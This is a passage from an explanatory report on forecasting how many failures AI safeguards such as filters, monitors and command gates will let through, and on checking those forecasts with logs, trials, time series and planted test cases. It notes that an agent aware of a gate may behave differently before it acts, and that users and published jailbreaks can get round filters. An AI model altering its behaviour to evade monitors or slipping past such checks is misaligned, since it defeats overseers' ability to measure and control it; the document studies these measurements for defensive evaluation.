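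A single new kind of failure can be far more common than this. Calculator hacking, for example, first appeared with GPT-5.1. At the rate it reached in GPT-5.4, it would occur about 1,400 times in 4 million sessions, assuming one reply per session. It is fairly mild, and Williams and colleagues found that an audit of simulated conversations would have revealed it before release.

Rarer kinds of failure are easier to miss. According to OpenAI, a test of 100,000 conversations reliably reveals only those that occur in about 0.003 percent of conversations or more. In 4 million sessions, a kind of failure at that rate would occur about 120 times, three times as many failures as the forecast allows for all unseen kinds together.

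### What existing logs can establish

New tests cost money, so operators want to know how much they can learn from existing logs. In *AGENT-RISK*, Zhao and colleagues replay each recorded episode under the proposed rule until the first step where that rule would have acted differently.

In one of their examples, a monitor gave an agent's four commands risk scores of 0.10, 0.20, 0.97 and 0.30, and the old gate let all four run. A new gate that blocks scores above 0.94 would act at the third command. The log shows what happened before that point. If the new gate ends the episode there, the operator can count any harm from the first two commands and leave out the rest. If it refuses the command and lets the agent try again, the log can't show what the agent does next. In general:

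harm under the new rule = harm in episodes the rule leaves alone + harm before the stop in episodes it ends + harm in episodes that continue after a refusal

A sufficiently detailed log supplies the first two terms but usually not the third.

Replay depends on the assumptions that nothing else changes, including the model, its tools and its users, and that the agent does not anticipate the new rule. An agent that knows about a gate may behave differently before the gate acts, as happened when the researchers announced it. The log can't confirm either assumption, because it records only what happened under the old rule.

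The third term explains why a log of 7,200 episodes was not enough to decide whether to approve either of two refuse-and-retry gates. After a refusal, anywhere from none to all of the agents might do harm. This left the outcome unknown in about 10 percent of episodes for the milder gate and about 35 percent for the stricter one.

Simple methods of estimating what would happen after a refusal were inaccurate. Treating every refusal as the end of the episode underestimated harm. Deleting the blocked commands and keeping the rest of the episode overestimated it by 2.3 and 2.5 percentage points for the two gates. Longer episodes leave more to estimate because the new rule has more chances to act. In a separate set of runs, the share of episodes unaffected by a retry gate fell from 77 to 57 percent as the episodes grew to 40 steps.

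The service with 1,000 failures has the same problem. If the operator replayed the old requests through the new filter, the filter would stop 875 of the 1,000 failures. The total would then be 125 if none of the blocked people get through later, and 1,000 if they all do. Doubling these figures gives 250 and 2,000, the same as the two simple forecasts. The operator can't tell from the old log where the answer lies between them, because nobody in it had to rephrase a blocked request.

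*Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* adds that a log contains only the requests that earlier rules let in, so replaying the log will leave out any that were rejected before they were recorded. A new rule may also change what people ask for.

### Carrying the uncertainty through

A forecast of 380 is less precise than it looks. The table gives an invented range for each input and shows how the total changes when only that input varies.

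| Input | Best case | Central | Worst case | Total failures a month |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Growth in use | 1.5 times | 2 times | 3 times | 285 to 570 |
| Ordinary failures stopped | 95% | 90% | 80% | 290 to 560 |
| Hard failures stopped | 50% | 20% | 0% | 320 to 420 |
| Unseen kinds, if use doubles | 0 | 40 | 120 | 340 to 460 |

The total is about 140 if every input takes its best value and 1,020 if every input takes its worst, but both are unlikely. A forecaster can instead draw a random value for each input, calculate the total, and repeat this many times, as *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* did for losses from cyberattacks. If values near the centre are the most likely and the inputs are independent, about 90 percent of the totals fall between 310 and 620. The average is about 450, higher than the original 380, because three of the four ranges extend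 further toward worse values than toward better ones.

The inputs may not be independent, because a new jailbreak could help people get both ordinary and hard requests past the filter. If the filter does well on all kinds of failure or badly on all of them, the range widens to roughly 260 to 680.

Uncertain forecasts can still help an operator choose between safeguards. *From Agent Failure Paths to Quantified Residual Risk* (2026) found that allowing for uncertainty widened the risk estimates for two scenarios but didn't change which was riskier. In the filter example, growth in use multiplies failures by the same factor under any filter, so an operator can compare two filters without knowing how much use will grow.

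These ranges leave out the possibility that the filter suddenly stops working. If someone publishes a jailbreak that defeats it completely for a month, the service will have 2,040 failures that month. A 5 percent chance of this raises the expected number from 380 to 463. Reporting the two cases separately is more useful, because a month with about 463 failures is unlikely if the filter either works as expected or fails completely.

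Clymer and colleagues simulate a collapse of an AI system's safeguards. In their example, risk takes three months to exceed the developer's limit after the safeguards fail, because a harmful project takes a beginner weeks or more. A developer who can repair the safeguards or restrict access within one month would act in time. Clymer and colleagues therefore try to bound the risk only one month ahead and have the developer keep testing throughout. This wouldn't work for harm that someone could cause within days.

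### How filters differ from dams

People can respond to a filter by changing their requests. A forecaster therefore needs results from testers who can see that the filter has blocked them and try again, as well as results from a fixed list of requests.

Engineers also know how much water a reservoir can hold, so they can calculate which floods will fill it, even if none has done so yet. Nobody can calculate in advance which request will defeat a filter. Testers have to search for one, and a search that finds nothing may just have been too short. Human review of alerts is more like a reservoir, because its capacity can be known. If a team can check 1,000 alerts a month, an operator can predict that it will leave 600 unchecked when growing use raises the monthly number from 800 to 1,600.

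The third difference is time. USGS compared rivers with at least 30 years of records before and after their dams. Williams and colleagues studied conversations from four models that OpenAI deployed between August 2025 and March 2026. At that pace, a forecast for a year from now would be about a model that doesn't exist yet, and a response curve measured today might not apply to it.

Some of the procedure for dams still works for an AI filter. The forecaster can estimate the failures that would occur without the filter, group them by difficulty and apply a different success rate to each group. Ordinary users' requests also seem to change slowly enough for old logs to help with a new model. But the response curve describes only one filter, one model and the attacks known at the time, so the operator has to measure it again when any of these changes. It would make little sense to extend the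 curve over decades, as engineers do for a dam.

### When only bounds are justified

Sometimes the evidence supports a range but no best estimate within it. If nobody has tested the filter on hard failures, its success rate on them could be anything from 0 to 100 percent. With the other inputs at their central values, the service would have between 220 and 420 failures a month. The forecaster could pick the midpoint, 320, but the evidence doesn't make it more likely than the other values.

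The same applies if a log can't show what people do after being blocked, or if a test finds no failures and so gives only an upper limit on the failure rate. Even the old limits may not hold for a new, untested model.

A range can be enough to make a decision. If the operator can accept 500 failures a month, the filter keeps failures within that limit even if it stops no hard failures, provided the other inputs are about right. If the limit is 300, the operator needs to test the filter on hard failures before deciding.

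## How can such a forecast be checked?

The simplest way to check a forecast of 380 failures a month is to wait a year and count them. That can work for failures that happen every day. A forecast of serious harm is harder to check, because it often leads people to prevent the harm, and nobody can then observe what would have happened otherwise.

### Warnings that look wrong afterwards

In October 2026 the makers of PHP, a programming language that runs about 70 percent of websites, released fixes for two flaws together called PHP2Shell. By 22 October attackers had made millions of attempts to exploit them, but German, Dutch and Japanese officials knew of none that had worked (Constantin, 2026, *PHP2Shell ‘more complicated than expected to exploit’, BSI says*). Whittaker (2026), in *PHP had a rough week for security*, wrote that the world had largely avoided a wave of mass hacks. By December,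 Irei (2026), in *PHP2Shell postmortem*, was asking whether the industry had overreacted.

Few break-ins could mean that the warning was right and website owners acted on it, or that the warning was exaggerated. Servers that nobody had fixed are better evidence. Many sites had probably not installed the fixes when the first attacks came, so the lack of known break-ins suggests that the flaws were hard to exploit, as Germany's cybersecurity agency said. But break-ins can go unnoticed for months.

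A filter's log of blocked requests is ambiguous in the same way. If a filter blocks 10,000 requests for help with a dangerous virus, the log looks the same whether none or 100 of the people asking would otherwise have done harm.

### Forecasts that alter outcomes

Economists met this problem in models that predicted an economy's output and prices from government policy, using coefficients estimated from past data. Robert Lucas (1976) objected in *Econometric Policy Evaluation* that these coefficients reflect decisions people made under the old policy, and so will change under a new one.

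One of his examples concerns inflation. Suppose businesses produce 0.5 percent more for each percentage point by which inflation exceeds what they expected. If they expect 2 percent, output is 1 percent above its trend in years when inflation reaches 4 percent. A government might conclude from the record that keeping inflation at 4 percent would permanently raise output. But businesses would come to expect 4 percent, and output would return to its trend.

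Economic forecasters kept their short-term predictions accurate by adjusting their models for recent errors. Lucas argued that this accuracy was no evidence that the models could predict the effect of a new policy. Similarly, a model that correctly predicts an AI service's failures every month under one filter has not been tested under a different filter.

Lucas thought people's responses would be easier to forecast if governments announced clear rules that everyone understood. AI developers are less free to do this, because the details of a filter can help people get past it.

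Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, call a prediction performative if it influences the outcome it is meant to predict. Suppose an operator assigns human reviewers in proportion to each month's forecast, and the reviewers prevent one failure for every two in the forecast. Without reviewers there would be 1,200 failures:

actual failures = 1,200 − 0.5 × forecast

A forecast of 1,200 failures leads to 600, so it looks twice as high as it should be. If the forecaster then predicts 600, the operator assigns fewer reviewers and there are 900 failures. Using each outcome as the next forecast gives 750, 825 and 788, and the numbers settle at 800, where the forecast and the outcome agree.

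Perdomo and colleagues call such a prediction performatively stable. Let θ be a model's parameters, D(θ) the distribution of data that results when people act on that model's predictions, and ℓ(Z; θ) the model's error on a data point Z. A model θ_S is stable if no other model has a lower average error on the data that θ_S produces:

θ_S = the θ that minimises E[ℓ(Z; θ)], where Z comes from D(θ_S)

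They proved that repeated retraining leads to a stable model if the data respond weakly enough to the predictions and the error measure meets certain conditions. If the data respond more strongly, the model may never settle. For instance, if reviewers prevented one failure for every failure in the forecast, the forecast in the example would alternate between 1,200 and zero forever. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026) proves that a broad class of methods for continually updating a model also reaches stability.

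A forecast can be stable even when the operator's decisions are bad. In the example, the operator gets exactly the 800 failures forecast, but assigning twice as many reviewers for each forecast failure would give a stable forecast of 600. Both forecasts are accurate, so accuracy alone gives the operator no reason to prefer the safer policy. Stability doesn't guarantee a small error either. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) describes a case where methods that look for a stable model end up with the largest possible error.

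### Hospital models that change their own data

Hospitals use models to predict which patients will become seriously ill, and doctors then treat those patients. In 2019 Lenert and colleagues warned that prognostic models "will be victims of their own success". *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* (Balcarcel, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a model that predicts dangerously low blood pressure in patients with sepsis. If doctors respond with fluids and drugs that work, the blood pressure never drops and the prediction looks wrong.

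Suppose a model correctly gives each of 100 patients a 40 percent risk of illness without treatment, and treatment prevents half of the cases, so only 20 patients become ill. A hospital that retrains the model on these results will get a risk of 20 percent for similar patients. If its doctors treat only people with a risk above 30 percent, they will stop treating this group, and the illness rate will return to 40 percent. An AI operator would make the same mistake by removing a filter because harmful requests rarely succeed while the filter is in place.

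ACP Internist's *AI predictive models shown to be potentially unreliable over time* (2023) summarises a simulation based on 130,000 intensive care admissions. After one round of retraining, a model for predicting death lost 9 to 39 percent of its specificity, the share of survivors it correctly identifies. When a hospital introduced two models together, each lowered the other's effective accuracy by 1 to 28 percent. A filter and a monitor could similarly interfere with each other's evaluation, because each changes the events that reach the other.

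A harmful model can also look accurate. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2023) describes a hypothetical hospital that gives radiotherapy only to the cancer patients its model predicts will live longest, those with slow-growing tumours. Fast-growing tumours respond better to radiotherapy, so the hospital withholds treatment from the patients who would benefit. They die sooner, which makes the model even better at separating long from short survival.

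They also prove, for a simple case with two groups of patients, that if a model's risk estimates match outcomes both before and after doctors start using it, the model has made no difference to those outcomes. Either the doctors treated each group as before, or they changed the treatment only where it had no effect. By the same logic, if a forecast of failures without a filter is still accurate after the filter starts, then either the filter isn't working or something else, such as growing use, has cancelled out its effect.

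Balcarcel and colleagues recommend models that make conditional forecasts, which predict what will happen under a stated treatment. These forecasts work best with data from randomised trials, but such trials can take years, and the model may be out of date by the time they finish.

### How long it takes to see a halving

Suppose a system has four serious failures a year, its operator knows that rate exactly, and a new safeguard halves it. The operator wants a test with at most a 5 percent chance of reporting a drop in the rate when there was none, and an 80 percent chance of detecting the halving if it is real (the test's power).

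The square root of a Poisson count has a standard deviation of about a half, whatever the rate. The number of years *t* therefore has to satisfy:

2 × (√(4t) − √(2t)) = 1.645 + 0.842

The numbers on the right are the standard deviations that correspond to 5 percent and 80 percent. Solving for *t* gives 4.5 years.

Exact Poisson probabilities give a slightly longer time. After 4.55 years, the old rate would produce about 18 failures and the new one about nine. If the operator reports a fall when there are 11 or fewer failures, the chance of a false alarm is 5 percent and the power is 79 percent. Reaching 80 percent power takes 4.9 years, because counts are whole numbers and the operator has to wait until the threshold can rise to 12 without pushing the chance of a false alarm above 5 percent.

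| Fall in a rate of four a year | New rate per year | Years needed to detect it |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 3.2 | about 35 |
| 50% | 2 | 4.9 |
| 90% | 0.4 | 1.2 |

An AI model is unlikely to stay unchanged for 4.9 years. At the pace of OpenAI's releases from August 2025 to March 2026, a company would deploy more than 20 models in that time. If a model is in use for one year, the test has only a 14 percent chance of detecting that a safeguard has halved its serious failures, so finding no significant fall is very weak evidence that the safeguard doesn't work. After two years, the chance of detection is 43 percent.

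The time needed is inversely proportional to the old rate. It is about six months for a service with 40 serious failures a year and almost 200 years for a disaster that happens once a decade. It gets longer if the operator has to estimate the old rate. With equally long records from before and after the safeguard, each would have to cover about nine years.

### What public incident records can show

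Combining incidents from many companies gives a larger sample, but public records may not reflect how often incidents actually happen. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) notes that existing databases contain only incidents that people have reported publicly or submitted voluntarily.

Abraham, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens*, tested the AI Incident Database against a better record, the reports California requires from companies testing self-driving cars. These companies must report every collision within ten days and their total mileage every year. For each source separately, the researchers used a statistical procedure to assign each month to one of six phases, such as "rapid expansion", according to how common incidents were and whether they were increasing.

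The two records gave the same phase in 15.3 percent of months, when chance alone would give 9.7 percent. Cohen's kappa measures agreement beyond chance on a scale where 0 is none and 1 is perfect:

κ = (0.153 − 0.097) / (1 − 0.097) = 0.062

The database also showed only two of the five dates at which the official record changed course. In 54 percent of months, it contained no self-driving incidents although companies had reported collisions, so the phases could not match. In the remaining months, they matched only about a third of the time. The paper counts 85 months in a period that spans 74, so the exact figures may need correcting, but an error of that size would hardly make the agreement strong.

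Abraham and colleagues had more success when they read the individual reports. They identified when the companies Waymo and Cruise began to affect the risk in California and when Cruise withdrew. However, they already knew the industry's history, so this wasn't a blind test.

Mileage also matters, because a count of incidents can hide a change in their rate. Between late 2020 and late 2024, the number of incidents in the database stayed flat while incidents per million miles appeared to fall, though the fall was not statistically significant. Most kinds of AI have no figure equivalent to mileage. The MIT AI Risk Repository's *AI Incident Tracker* shows that incidents caused by a lack of capability or robustness have made up a smaller share of reports each year since 2021. That share could have shrunk even if the number of such incidents rose, because reports about generated images, voices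 and video grew dramatically in the same period.

The EU's AI Act now requires providers of the most powerful models to report serious incidents. These reports would help forecasters more if companies also had to disclose how much people use each system.

### Comparison groups and staged release

Van Amsterdam and colleagues consider a cluster-randomised trial the best test of a hospital model. Researchers randomly choose which doctors or hospitals get the model, then compare patient outcomes between those with it and those without it. An AI operator could test a filter the same way, by randomly choosing which customer organisations get it. Assigning whole organisations is better than assigning individuals, because colleagues may share accounts or ways around the filter.

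Using a comparison group takes time and lets some harm through. If half the customers of the service with 1,000 monthly failures had the filter, the operator would see its effect on ordinary failures within a day. The same test as above would take about five and a half months to detect the filter's much smaller effect on hard failures. In that time, the unfiltered half would have about 2,400 failures that the filter would have stopped.

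Leaving some users without a filter might be acceptable for minor errors, but not for requests about biological weapons. The operator could instead compare a new filter with the old one, so that everyone has some protection. For the system with four serious failures a year, even a full comparison would be impractical, because splitting its users in half would raise the time needed to detect a halving of the failure rate to 18 years.

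Staged release reduces the ethical problem of withholding a safeguard from a comparison group. The operator introduces the safeguard to a few randomly chosen organisations at a time, and those still waiting serve as the comparison group. If the operator couldn't have protected everyone at once, nobody waits longer because of the study. Staging also limits the damage if the safeguard causes failures. But the comparison ends when the last group gets the safeguard, so it can miss attackers who take months to adapt.

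### Interrupted time series

If everyone gets the safeguard on the same day, the operator can extend the earlier trend and compare it with what happened next. This method is called an interrupted time series. A common form uses time as the driver in the earlier Poisson model and adds one term:

log λ(t) = a + b·t + c·1[t ≥ τ] + d·(t − τ)·1[t ≥ τ]

The new coefficient, d, lets the trend change after the safeguard starts. Suppose failures had been falling by 20 a month and stood at 1,000 when a filter started. Six months later there are 700. The old trend would have led to 880, so if nothing else changed, the filter accounts for 180 of the 300-failure drop.

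This method needs few resources and leaves nobody unprotected, but if a new model is released on the same day as the filter, the method can't separate their effects. The operator can partly account for other causes by also tracking failures that the filter can't affect, much as USGS used undammed rivers for comparison.

Small counts can also make a check unreliable. Abraham and colleagues looked for changes in deepfake incidents after various policies. They found a significant fall after TikTok changed its rules in August 2020, but no benefit from later, broader measures such as the AI Act. Recorded deepfake incidents were close to zero every month until 2023, so the TikTok result depends on very few events.

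### Near misses and planted cases

Near misses are events that could have caused harm but didn't, such as an agent trying to delete a database and failing because it lacked permission. They are more common than accidents, so their rate can be measured sooner. They are a good guide to accidents only if the ratio of near misses to accidents stays the same, and a safeguard can change that ratio. Suppose a system has four accidents and 160 near misses a year. A monitor that stops half the accidents at the last moment turns them into near misses, giving two accidents and 162 near misses. An operator who watched only the near misses would think the system had become slightly more dangerous.

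An operator can estimate how many failures a monitor misses by hiding known examples of misbehaviour among the records it checks and counting how many it flags. Suppose the monitor catches 90 percent of the planted examples and records 45 real failures a month, which implies 50 in total. After a training fix, it records only 24 real failures a month, but it now catches just 40 percent of the planted examples. The implied total is then about 60, a fifth more than before, even though recorded failures fell by almost half.

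The accuracy of the estimate depends on how closely the planted cases resemble real ones. Old examples may be easier to catch than the behaviour that remains after a fix, and a model in a live exercise may recognise the test. Planted cases also take reviewers' time. They should contain no usable dangerous information and have no access to outside systems, since AISI's cybersecurity test affected real people when an agent could reach the internet.

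### Scoring a conditional forecast

A conditional forecast should be scored only if its condition was met. The forecast of 380 failures a month was conditional on use of the service doubling. If use triples and there are 560 failures, the difference between 560 and 380 combines the error about growth with any error about the filter. Running the same calculation with the actual growth gives 570, so the estimates of the filter's performance were about right. The forecaster should publish the calculation beforehand, so that only the measured inputs can change afterwards.

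The condition also needs to be precise. "If the company installs a better filter" is too vague to score. A usable condition specifies the filter version, the share of traffic it covers and the date by which it must be running.

A forecaster may give one forecast with the safeguard and another without it, but only one of those conditions can occur. A good score for the forecast with the safeguard therefore doesn't confirm the estimated benefit, because the other forecast might have been badly wrong. Companies also tend to install safeguards when they expect trouble, so the forecasts that get scored may come from unusually dangerous periods. Randomly assigning the safeguard solves both problems where it is ethical.

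A single result is weak evidence of a forecaster's skill, but evaluators can combine results from different safeguards. If a forecaster gives 90 percent ranges for 20 safeguards, about 18 of the ranges should contain the actual number. If only 12 do, the ranges are too narrow. This check takes much less time than waiting for rare disasters, but it tests the forecaster mainly on common failures.

### When to make a new estimate

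*There is no such thing as a validated prediction model* observes that every prediction model has an expiry date, usually unstated. For AI, particular events are a better guide than the passage of time to when a forecast is out of date, and most of these events affect only part of the forecast.

| Change | What to estimate again |
|---|---|
| The developer replaces or retrains the model | How often it fails, and what share of each kind of failure gets past each safeguard |
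| The operator changes a filter or its threshold | The share of each kind of failure it stops |
| Someone publishes a working jailbreak | The share the filter stops, and how many people try to get past it |
| The service gains many users or new tools | Exposure, and harm per failure |
| The operator changes its monitor or its logs | The share of failures that the records include |
| Another safeguard starts or stops | The mix of failures that reaches the existing ones |

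An unexpected result should also prompt a new estimate, but frequent checks cause false alarms. If an alarm has a 5 percent chance of going off in any month when nothing has changed, it has a 46 percent chance of doing so at least once in a year. Reducing the monthly chance to 1 percent lowers the yearly chance to 11 percent, but the operator will then be slower to notice real changes.

The new estimate shouldn't use the latest failure counts without adjustment, because the safeguards have already lowered them, as treatment did for the hospital model. The forecaster has to add back the failures that the safeguards stopped, so the log needs to include them.
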